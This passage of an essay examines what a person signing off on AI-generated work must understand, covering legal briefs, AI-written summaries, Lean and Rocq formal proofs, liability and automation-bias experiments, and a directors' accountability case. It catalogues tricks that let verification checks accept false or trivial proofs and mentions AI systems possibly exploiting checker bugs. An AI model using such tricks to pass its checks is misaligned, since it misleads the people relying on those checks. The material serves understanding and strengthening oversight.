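It is also unclear whether people look harder at the parts they consider critical. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code, and half required extra human review for high-risk changes, so many already follow some version of the middle position. But differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities such as testing, planning and security work explained only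 about 2%.

Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven kinds of action for which agents seek permission, such as running commands or opening sensitive files. For six of the seven, the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving requests without close review more often than other developers did. These are self-reports about approving actions, not reviewing finished code, and a quick approval can be reasonable when the action is familiar. Still, an organisation that adopts the middle position can't assume that its signers will concentrate on the critical parts just because the stakes are high.

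Errors can also arise when parts of the work contradict each other. Page nine of the brief may argue that the client kept working through March because the buyer seemed content, while the damages calculation on page thirty-one assumes that work stopped in February. Either page could pass a careful review on its own. The formula p(1 − c)L does not account for such errors because it treats each part separately. The PCAOB, by contrast, defines its risks in terms of misstatements that matter "individually or in combination".

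Hill describes how such failures arise even when everyone involved is competent. An analyst concludes that option A is best if demand stays high and a certain supplier remains available, and adds that her confidence is moderate. An AI system summarises the analysis, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and the executive reads that the analysis identified option A as optimal. Nobody made an obvious mistake, but the conditions have disappeared. Hill calls this "qualification attrition" and points out that it can happen as easily in a long report as in a short one.

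Defenders of the middle position can reply that the connections between parts are also critical parts. Somebody should be able to say which assumptions several sections share and what happens to the damages if the waiver argument fails. Nobody can examine every connection, since forty pages make 780 pairs, but only a few pairs rest on the same disputed fact. When several people divide the work, Zhu and colleagues suggest testing whether they can combine what they know before anyone relies on them. This reply works well for a brief but is less reassuring for a large body of software, where people may not discover that two components depend on each other until one fails.

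The most worrying objection concerns AI-written summaries, because a busy signer is likely to ask the system that wrote the deliverable which parts are important. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), two AI models summarised the same investor call by the weapons maker Lockheed Martin. One listed Golden Dome, an American missile-defence programme, as a main source of new growth. The other kept management's warnings that nobody could yet quantify Golden Dome and that older helicopter and missile programmes might still cause trouble. A third model, asked to judge the company's prospects, gave a neutral assessment after reading either the full source or the second summary, but an optimistic one after reading the first.

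That is a single example, and the reader was a machine. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) similarly found that, in some fields, a language model judged a scientific paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. Human authors write overconfident summaries too, so the problem didn't start with AI. But a signer who sees only the summary cannot tell that a warning is missing, and that warning may be the reason a part is critical.

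One remedy is to audit the summary against the original. In the Lockheed example, an automated audit compared both summaries with the relevant passages and selected the more careful one, without any information about what effect either would have on the third model. Another remedy is to ask for the omissions directly, as Lumbroso's projects do by requiring every report of finished work to name what the AI system did not verify. Somebody still has to check that list, but the signer can use it to decide where to look first.

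In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026), a design engineer at the software company Notion, describes having an AI system explain each code change, starting with the background and purpose. He reads the explanation first and then the code itself. The explanation ends with a five-question quiz, and he will not send code to colleagues until he can pass it. He does the same when he reviews other people's code.

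Litt's motive differs from an auditor's, because he thinks people should understand AI agents' work mainly so that they can contribute the next idea. He expects the agents to get better at verifying the work themselves. If he is right, some parts are worth understanding even when they are almost certainly correct, because the signer will have to decide how to change them later. The quiz in his routine is useful for accountability because he can fail it. A signer who only reads a clear explanation may be left with the illusion of understanding that Keil described.

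The quiz is weak because an AI system also writes the questions. If the explanation leaves out the odd definition of "delivery", the quiz probably will too. Litt has some protection because he then reads the code. The lawyer could protect herself similarly by closely reading a few randomly chosen pages of the brief and checking whether the summary mentioned everything on them that she would have wanted to know.

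## The view that reliable checks can replace understanding

A lawyer who compares a summary with a few random pages still depends on her own understanding of those pages. Under a third view, she could depend on a check instead, if it were reliable enough and she knew what it covered. Kleppmann (2025) takes this view of software in *Prediction*. He would much rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. If the system can do that, he will prefer its code to handwritten code.

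The view is most convincing in mathematics, where computers can check proofs that are far too long for anyone to read. In September 2026 Claude produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean within 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Claude's proof is 13 million lines long, whereas the first proof, by Andrew Wiles in 1995, was 129 pages long and took mathematicians months to verify.

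### How Lean checks a proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory a person could do this by hand, but there are so many steps that mathematicians use software, most often Lean. These few lines of Lean prove something about prime numbers:

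```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ d, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n

theorem one_is_prime : IsPrime 1 :=
  fun d h => Or.inl (Nat.dvd_one.mp h)
```

The first two lines define a natural number n as prime if every number d that divides n equals 1 or n. The next line is the formal statement that 1 is prime under this definition. The last line is the proof term, the complete argument written as code. It takes any number d and evidence h that d divides 1, then uses a fact from Lean's library (only 1 divides 1) to produce evidence that d equals 1, which is one of the two possibilities the definition allows.

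A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks the term and accepts it only if every step obeys the rules of logic and the term proves the statement. People and AI systems usually build terms with commands called tactics instead of writing them by hand. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* shows that even 2 + 2 = 4 goes through this process. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that Lean is a big piece of code but users have to trust only the kernel. So it does little harm if a model such as Claude invents a step, because the kernel rejects the term and Claude has to try again.

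The kernel correctly accepts the proof above, because 1 satisfies the definition. But mathematicians don't count 1 as prime. The definition's author left out the condition that n must be at least 2. With that condition, a proof would have to establish that 1 is at least 2, and the kernel would reject every attempt. Without that condition, the kernel cannot detect the mistake, because the definition is its only information about what the author meant by "prime".

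A mistake like this could do real damage. Some encryption is secure only because it is hard to find the two primes whose product is a given very large number. Suppose the specification for a key generator required every key to be the product of two primes, and used this definition. A program that always multiplied one prime by 1 would meet the specification, but its keys would provide no security.

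### What a person still has to read

In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny ran a similar definition of "prime" through Lean, along with five other files that each contained a trick, and recorded what exposed them. All six files compiled.

| Trick | Apparent result | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a false assumption | 2 + 2 = 5 | Listing the assumptions |
| Leaving a placeholder where the proof should be | 2 + 2 = 5 | Listing the assumptions |
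| Switching the kernel off | 2 + 2 = 5 | Running the kernel again |
| Using a number system that contains only 0 | 2 + 2 = 5 | Reading the statement |
| Redefining the plus sign | 2 + 2 = 5 | Reading the definitions |
| Leaving "at least 2" out of the definition of a prime | 1 is prime | Reading the definition |

The last three files passed every automatic check, including a second kernel that another programmer wrote independently. Their proofs are valid, but only a reader can tell that they don't prove what they seem to. For instance, if 0 is the only number, then 2 + 2 and 5 both equal 0.

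Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena Project's blog, turned these concerns into four questions on 12 November in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The first is whether the Lean statement matches the claim in ordinary language. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows a, b and c to be 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this quickly, and even if nobody did, the kernel would never accept a proof of it because the statement is false. The kernel offers some protection against definitions that make a theorem false, but none against those that make it too easy, as with the primes.

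Some statements take much longer to read. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of Nguyen's example, the classification of finite simple groups. The file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated of these definitions. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistake in such complicated definitions would probably have made the theorem false. The inference is reasonable but weakest for mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove.

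The code can also prove something true and relevant that isn't the advertised result. Buzzard reports that of the 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem at all, and that OpenAI had never claimed it did.

Buzzard's next question is whether the code compiles. When Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He would not endorse the result until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. So even repeating a check may require help from the organisation that produced the work.

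He then asks whether the code proves the theorem as stated. Lean displays blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel accepts its proof, but The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that they appear even when the proof uses an unfinished earlier result. A single command lists the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that the whole argument uses. There should be at most three, all standard in Lean. Any others mean that the proof is incomplete or that the theorem holds only if the extra assumptions do. Somebody has to read this list, but it takes a few seconds.

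Buzzard's last question is whether the code exploits a bug in the kernel. This matters more for machine-written proofs, and The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. For these it recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes the statement in a separate file and leaves the proof blank. The tool then confirms that the AI system has proved exactly that statement using only the permitted axioms, and it can check the proof with several kernels. Rute (2025) had asked for something like this in an online discussion among Lean users, because nobody wanted to search thousands of lines of AI-generated code for subtle tricks. With comparator, a person has to read only the short file and the definitions it uses.

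Many people may already have read those definitions. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, includes statements of famous problems, and the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that the library's maintainers have confirmed the translations are correct. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, which presumably helped the specialists certify Alpöge's proof so quickly. For a theorem that isn't in Mathlib, the guide requires a Lean expert to confirm the statement.

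The correspondence between words and code needs checking even when nobody is trying to cheat. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how Buzzard's questions were applied to an AI-written website's 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved. AI agents compared the statements with the files, so machines can evidently help with this part too. But anyone who relies on such an agent is again trusting a reader's judgement, without a proof that it is right.

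### From theorems to software

Engineers mostly check software with tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test suite only samples the program's behaviour. In *fuzzing*, a more thorough kind of testing, a computer generates huge numbers of inputs and looks for crashes. *who watches the watchers* describes an AI agent that fuzzed a file-compression program with about 105 million runs. There are about 4.3 billion possible four-byte inputs, so those runs could cover at most 2.4% of even these short inputs. A proof, by contrast, holds for every input its theorem covers.

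In October 2026 Anthropic and the start-up Theorem turned fuzz tests into theorems for Claude to prove. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the engineers automatically converted existing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then had to prove that no input below a certain size could cause a failure. Claude also found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including one in the library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

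OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines of Rocq, a proof system, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts them at a billion. No engineer who relies on one of these libraries will read them, and this seems fine to the extent that the engineer knows what the theorems cover.

The proofs cover less than the phrase "formally verified library" might suggest. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they guarantee that programs built around 239 particular test entry points will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The guarantee applies to inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. It does not cover code that the entry points never reach, or the different machine code that the same library becomes on another type of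 processor. An image library that returned the wrong picture without crashing would also pass, unless the original test included an assertion about the picture.

A theorem about a program's output can be just as easy to overestimate. The compression program in *who watches the watchers* comes with a proof that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. A program that left its input unchanged, and so compressed nothing, would also satisfy this theorem. The theorem also does not cover decompressing files that the program did not compress itself, such as one constructed by an attacker. An engineer who approves the program has to notice both gaps, or ask for further theorems that close them.

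In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude that when proofs become easy to produce, the difficult work shifts to writing the specification, modeling the machine and choosing assumptions. They work for a company that sells help with these tasks, but the examples support their conclusion. Keles is very optimistic about formal verification, but hearing that a system is "formally verified" doesn't give him much confidence in it, because people use the phrase to mean such different things.

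### Old objections to machine-checked work

Computer scientists had this argument long before language models existed. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading its proof, discussing it and using it in their own work. They thought nobody would do this with the long, tedious proofs that programs require, and that real programs have complex specifications that keep changing. For signers, their case leads to three objections: the specification may be wrong, the checker may be wrong, and a correct result that nobody understands may not be worth much.

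The best reply to the worry about specifications is that people can test them as well as read them. Whoever wrote the faulty definition could have tried to prove that 2 is prime and that 1 is not. The proof about 1 would have failed, revealing the omission. Definitions in Mathlib get many such tests, because other people keep using them to prove further results and are likely to notice when something that should be true can't be proved. Testing makes errors in specifications much less likely, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A test can show only that a definition agrees with the facts somebody thought to check, and a person still has to judge whether the whole statement captures what the recipients want.

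The objection about the checker is that it leads to a regress, because a kernel is itself a program that a second program would have to check, and so on. The problem became real in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a false Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple procedure for generating numbers. He had produced the disproof with AI assistance. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition, which made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which anything follows. Developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the bug.

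A week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, also accepted the false proof. Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel had skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof relied on both flaws. If two checkers each missed one bad proof in a thousand and their errors were independent, both would miss only one in a million. That figure understates the risk when the producer of a proof can search for a combination of bugs to exploit. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen a report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, was no help because its developer had copied the relevant part of its design from the official kernel.

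In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), a critic who helped develop the rival proof system Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a logical error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared relying on a second checker to towing a spare car that also breaks down. He would prefer a much smaller kernel that assumes a few basic principles, with everything else derived from them, so that a mistake in the complicated parts cannot create a contradiction. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught every one. This is good evidence that independent checkers help, but it is not quite the example Paulson asked for, because the researchers were looking for bugs and nobody was relying on a false proof.

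Bugs outside the kernel can mislead people too. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean's check marks beside a very short, nonsensical proof of the theorem. The proof exploited a fault in how Lean extracted pieces of text, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. A signer who looked only at the check marks would have accepted it.

The strongest reply to the regress is a checker that comes with its own proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, supervised Claude as it wrote such a checker, a kernel called con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude proved that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless that set theory contains one. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how the Lean community used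 it to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

Some of the regress remains, because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof and the software that turns con-leche into a running program may have bugs. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language and to prove that the translation follows the same method. An error would now probably have to get past several programs that share little code, and also happen to favour the false theorem. Breitner has also never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. The regress objection therefore fails in practice, provided that the signer uses current versions of several kernels. It would be odd to reject a proof for this reason but accept one that only human referees had checked. Hardwig's chain of trust also ends where it should, with people such as Breitner who can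 explain how the checkers work.

Even some people who formalise mathematics for a living support the objection about usefulness. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so a formal proof is valuable only for what it offers beyond correctness. They expect Claude's 13 million lines to have little lasting value. In an earlier project on the densest way to pack spheres, a team that tried to clean up AI-generated Lean code found it easier to start again.

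But sometimes people do need to know whether a result is correct, as Avigad and colleagues acknowledge in the case of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The version in ordinary language is mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean proof has left little doubt that the result is right. In software, correctness is often nearly all that anyone wants. Users of libexpat don't hope to learn anything from a proof that it won't crash. The complaint about constant change is also weaker now, because an AI system that can write a proof in days can write another after the next update. So the usefulness objection still holds for mathematics, where people want to build on a proof's ideas, but mostly fails for code that only has to work.

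### How much is left to understand

The shorter the specification, the more checking reduces what a person has to understand. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's use of AI agents to prove security properties of the actual machine code of Signal, the encrypted messaging service. One of these properties is that someone who steals the current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. The proofs take up about 6.5 million lines. They rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which specify the properties and describe how the processor behaves.

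That is a reduction by a factor of 250, but 26,000 lines would still fill more than 500 pages at 50 lines per page. They are also harder to read than most code, and fewer engineers are trained to read them. An organisation that adopted this approach would need fewer people to review programs, but it would need some who could tell whether a formal definition of secrecy matches what its users expect.

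In the formula p(1 − c)L, c is the chance of catching an error. A good kernel brings c very close to 1 for every step of a proof, but leaves it near 0 for a definition that makes the theorem too easy. The critical part is then almost entirely the specification. A signer who understands the specification can explain what the work guarantees, what it leaves out and why people should believe the guarantee. Alpöge could do all of that for the Riemann hypothesis. That is enough if he is vouching only for the proof's correctness, but not if he is also promising that he can explain why the theorem is true.

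This approach helps the lawyer with the forty-page brief much less, because her main claim can't be stated formally for a kernel to check. Whether the buyer's conduct amounted to a waiver depends on how a judge weighs two late deliveries and a few emails. Checking her citations automatically would only give her more time to study that argument.

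## The view that accountability rests on liability, not understanding

Under a fourth view, the lawyer may use the time she has saved to study her argument or to go home early, as long as she bears the consequences if the brief fails. She decides how much of the argument to understand based on how much risk she is willing to take, as she would when buying insurance.

This view is attractive partly because nobody has to find out what she understood. A court can fairly easily establish that a cited decision doesn't exist and that she signed the brief, but it would struggle to determine how well she understood the waiver argument at five o'clock. The view also fits everyday experience. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Emma Wiles, a Boston University researcher who studies how managers supervise AI, says she would probably read a ChatGPT-drafted email before sending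 it, "because it has my name at the bottom".

### Why liability might be enough

Many economists and legal scholars hold that the law should place a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. That person has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The client can't tell a good waiver argument from a bad one without hiring a second lawyer, so it makes sense to place the loss on the first lawyer. The court also doesn't have to specify which precautions that lawyer should take. She knows better than a rule-maker whether to read every page, ask a colleague or buy better software, and she can change her approach when the software improves.

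In the invented figures for the brief, understanding the key assumption reduced the lawyer's expected loss from an error in it from 1.8 units to 0.6. If she has to pay for the whole loss, she has a financial reason to study the assumption whenever that costs her less than 1.2 units. But if clients recover only a quarter of such losses from their lawyers, studying saves her only 0.3 units. If it costs her 0.5, she has no financial reason to do it, even though it would reduce the expected harm by 1.2 units. Liability deters properly only if people notice the harm, trace it to the signer and collect from her.

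Even perfect liability would not always lead her to understand the brief. If a colleague could catch the same errors for 0.2 units, she would do better to pay the colleague and leave the argument unread. A defender of this view would see nothing wrong with that. On the defender's own theory, then, liability leads people to take care, but it leads them to understand the work only when that is the least expensive way to take care.

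The most familiar precedent is an employer's liability for harm its employees cause at work. If a bakery's driver hits a parked car on his round, the bakery generally has to pay, even if its owner wasn't there and has never driven a van. The owner chose the driver, sets his schedule, profits from his deliveries and can insure against accidents. A law firm that has an AI system draft its briefs is in a similar position. An employer can owe compensation for work it neither saw nor understood, so Oxford Political Review's *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) is too sweeping when it claims that several branches of law, from product liability to data protection, assume somebody understands the code. But the bakery has an advantage over the law firm, because its driver can explain what happened and has his own reasons to avoid a crash.

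The signer may also not be the person who can prevent the error at the lowest cost. If a model regularly invents court decisions, its developer could fix the fault once for every lawyer who uses it. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* points out that software contracts still contain the kind of disclaimers that courts threw out for physical products during the last century. The lawyer may therefore bear the loss because of the terms she accepted, even when the developer could have prevented it for less.

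### What accountability did in the experiments

If the deterrence argument is right, people should check a machine more carefully when they have to answer for the result. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues tested this in flight simulations between 1996 and 2000.

Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes the kind of error the researchers hoped to reduce. Eighty students tracked a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid was fallible but that the gauges were always right. The aid gave no alert for six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students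 followed it an average of 3.92 times. They weren't especially trusting, since they guessed that the aid caught 81% of events when it caught 94%. They also did slightly better overall than students without it.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights and imposed accountability on some of them, which made no significant difference to their performance. A later analysis of the same data found that pilots who said they felt accountable had double-checked the automation more often. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues reported a similar pattern in two groups of people in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996). But researchers cannot randomly assign a feeling, and careful people may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

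Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment from 2000 is better evidence for deterrence. According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), they told some participants beforehand that they were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants verified the aid's recommendations more and showed less automation bias. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a comparable result. In that study, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

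One possible explanation for the pilots' result is that professionals already feel answerable for their work, so an experimenter can do little to increase that feeling. If so, threatening a conscientious lawyer with more liability may not change much either. Bodkin and colleagues cite the group's 1996 work as experimental evidence that people verify more when they feel accountable, and they expect comprehension audits to increase verification as a side effect. The pilots' result suggests that this depends on whether the audits change how accountable people feel.

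Recent experiments with AI are less encouraging. Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters and choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard presented as an AI system rated the applicants, and the researchers had planted three mistakes in each set of ratings. For example, the dashboard overrated two people who lacked an essential qualification and underrated a third because it didn't recognise an Austrian academic title. Participants could find the mistakes only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

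The researchers told one group that European data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. They told a second group that similar systems sometimes make errors, and gave a control group neither message. The warning about errors increased checking, as measured by recorded clicks, pages and times, but the message about responsibility did not. Even so, participants in the responsibility group were more likely than the others to say they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible. Nobody faced a real penalty, so this was a weak test of liability, but it is a reason to distrust signers who say their responsibility makes them careful.

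*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) raised the stakes and found that pressure could make people's reliance on AI advice more or less appropriate, depending on the conditions. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment that varies people's accountability for an AI tool's errors, is due to run until December 2027.

People can also lose the sense that the work is theirs. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) describes an experiment by Wiles in which 1,261 managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. The researchers attributed the same documents to an AI tool, a human colleague called Alex or an AI team member called Alex-3. The label made little difference across the sample. But managers whose companies already treated AI systems as employees monitored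 Alex-3's work 16% less intensively than the tool's, and relied more on other people to check it. A second reviewer may not make up for this. In another of Skitka's simulations, mentioned by Kupfer and colleagues, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

Price also affects whether managers seek review, as the economic argument predicts. In Wiles's control group, 98% of managers asked for an additional review when it was free, but only 45% did when it carried a cost.

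Most of these experiments measured errors and checking, which people can improve on without being able to explain anything. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people manage resources alongside an AI agent, half of whom expected to have to justify their strategy. Those people shared more, but this doesn't show they could explain their strategy any better. So far, there is evidence that accountability sometimes increases checking, but hardly any that it produces understanding.

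### Blame without control

The philosophical objection is that liability may fall on someone who could not have done better. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, considers machines that keep learning, so their makers and operators cannot predict, even in principle, what they will do. He argues that these people cannot be morally responsible or liable for the results. In his view, society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a gap in which nobody is answerable.

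Matthias was writing about machines that act, whereas a brief does nothing until someone files it. The lawyer couldn't predict what the AI system would write, but she could read the brief before filing it. His argument therefore does not excuse her if she had enough time and could have refused to sign. It applies better to an engineer whose employer expects him to approve 200 code changes a day. The argument is also stronger against blaming people than against making them pay. The bakery's owner did nothing wrong, yet few people think it outrageous that she has to pay for the damaged car.

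In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examines blame that falls on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in automated systems, the nearest human operator often absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board.

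Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual stall protection. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. Another pushed his own stick forward, but neither man could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The nose eventually rose so steeply that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. Shortly before the crash, one of them said "we don't understand anything". The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

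American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes, but she argues that years of monitoring an autopilot had left the junior pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and that the certification rules made them the only part of the system that could fail. Under American standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. A developer that tells lawyers to check everything its model writes has made a similar arrangement.

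Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, not about legal liability, and she accepts that operators aren't always blamed. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. Her argument still weakens the economic case for making the signer pay. If the signer can't prevent a loss, making the signer pay for it deters nobody and gives the people who could prevent it less reason to do so.

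Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* explains how signers can end up in that position without anyone planning it. As the number of AI-generated decisions grows, the organisation keeps the same named reviewer, who gradually becomes unable to review them in practice. For example, a radiologist may remain responsible for every scan while an AI system multiplies the number she has to get through.

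The essay cites the American health insurer Cigna, whose claims system reportedly let company doctors reject claims in batches after an average of 1.2 seconds each. Doctors still issued every rejection, but they could not have explained many of them. The essay suggests that an organisation can detect this problem early by asking what would happen if it used its AI system a hundred times as much. Somebody would have to review the extra decisions, stop the system if necessary, investigate its failures and answer to the people it harmed. An organisation that cannot name who would do this has designed its oversight for a smaller system.

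### Making the organisation pay

Defenders of liability can answer much of this by placing liability on the organisation instead of the individual. A law firm, for example, decides how many briefs a lawyer signs in a day, which AI system she uses and whether she may miss a deadline to fix a mistake. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets can make it rational for people to rely on a machine's output. If so, penalising them leaves the targets in place, whereas an organisation that pays for the errors has a reason to change the targets.

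This also partly answers Matthias, since an organisation can decide whether to use an unpredictable system at all. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics arguing that a system's autonomy should not by itself create a responsibility gap.

Holding the organisation liable is better than punishing whoever happened to sign, at least where the organisation controls the conditions of the work. But it does not remove the incentive to skimp on review. If a firm's errors caused $20 million of harm a year and the people harmed recovered only $4 million, the firm would save money by paying the claims instead of spending $10 million on proper review. The law also still holds some individuals responsible, through sanctions on lawyers and statutory duties on certain signers.

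A payment also doesn't explain what went wrong. Suppose the lawyer's client loses because the brief relied on the wrong kind of contract, and her firm's insurer compensates him in full. He may still want to know whether his next contract has the same weakness, and the insurer can settle the claim even if nobody can tell him. In Bovens's terms, he gets consequences but no explanation. Researchers who spend two years building on a false result may not even get compensation, because they usually have nobody to sue.

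Compensation also arrives after the harm. The prospect of paying may make lawyers more careful on average, but someone still has to notice the mistake in a particular brief before it is filed. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses an operation needs someone to reverse the decision while the operation can still help. An organisation can appoint people to answer questions about AI-generated work and stop bad work in time, but they will have to understand the critical parts of the work, whoever pays when it fails.

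## What the law demands of people who sign for others' work

Long before AI systems could draft anything, judges had to decide what a signer must understand, because company directors, engineers and ministers have always signed work that other people prepared. Judges often ask what the signer understood, so accountability in law means more than liability. But they expect much more understanding from some signers than from others, and sometimes they refuse to ask.

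### Directors who approve accounts

The most detailed answer is in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011). ASIC, the companies regulator, sued seven directors and the chief financial officer of Centro, a shopping centre owner. In September 2007 the directors had approved annual accounts that presented about $1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They also omitted guarantees of about US$1.75 billion that Centro had given, after the financial year ended, for an associated company's short-term debts. An investor who read the accounts would have thought Centro had much longer to find the money than it did.

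Nobody else had noticed the errors either. Centro's managers assured the directors that the accounts met accounting standards, and the auditors, PwC, cleared the accounts. That year's financial statements ran to more than 3,000 pages. An experienced auditor who testified for the directors said it would be "rare indeed" for non-executive directors, who oversee a company without running it, to catch this kind of mistake.

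Justice Middleton nevertheless found that all seven directors had broken the law. He described them as intelligent, experienced and conscientious, and nobody accused them of dishonesty. But they had relied entirely on managers and advisers, and he held that directors must "read, understand and focus upon" the reports that the law requires them to approve.

He required a fairly basic understanding. Directors had to know that accounts separate debts due within 12 months from later ones, and that a company must disclose important events that happen after its financial year ends. They also had to compare the accounts with what they already knew about the company. Each of them knew about the debts and the guarantees, so they should have questioned the accounts. Even their own expert agreed that the accounts' note on classifying debt was clear in plain English.

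The directors could leave bookkeeping, checking figures and the finer points of accounting standards to others. ASIC argued only that they should have spotted an apparent error and asked the managers about it, which didn't require them to be sure that the accounts were wrong.

This is very close to the view that a signer must understand the critical parts. The directors objected that debt classification looked critical only in hindsight, since the finance team had not mentioned it in its papers on that year's accounting issues. Justice Middleton rejected this argument. His position is reasonable for debt, because a company that can't repay or refinance on time may collapse, but it means that signers cannot safely let subordinates decide which parts are critical.

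A director who read every line without applying what he knew would still not have met the standard. Directors also cannot excuse themselves by saying they lack the ability. Justice Middleton cited an earlier case in which the court refused to lower the standard for a man who had left school at 14 and spent his life growing fruit and vegetables.

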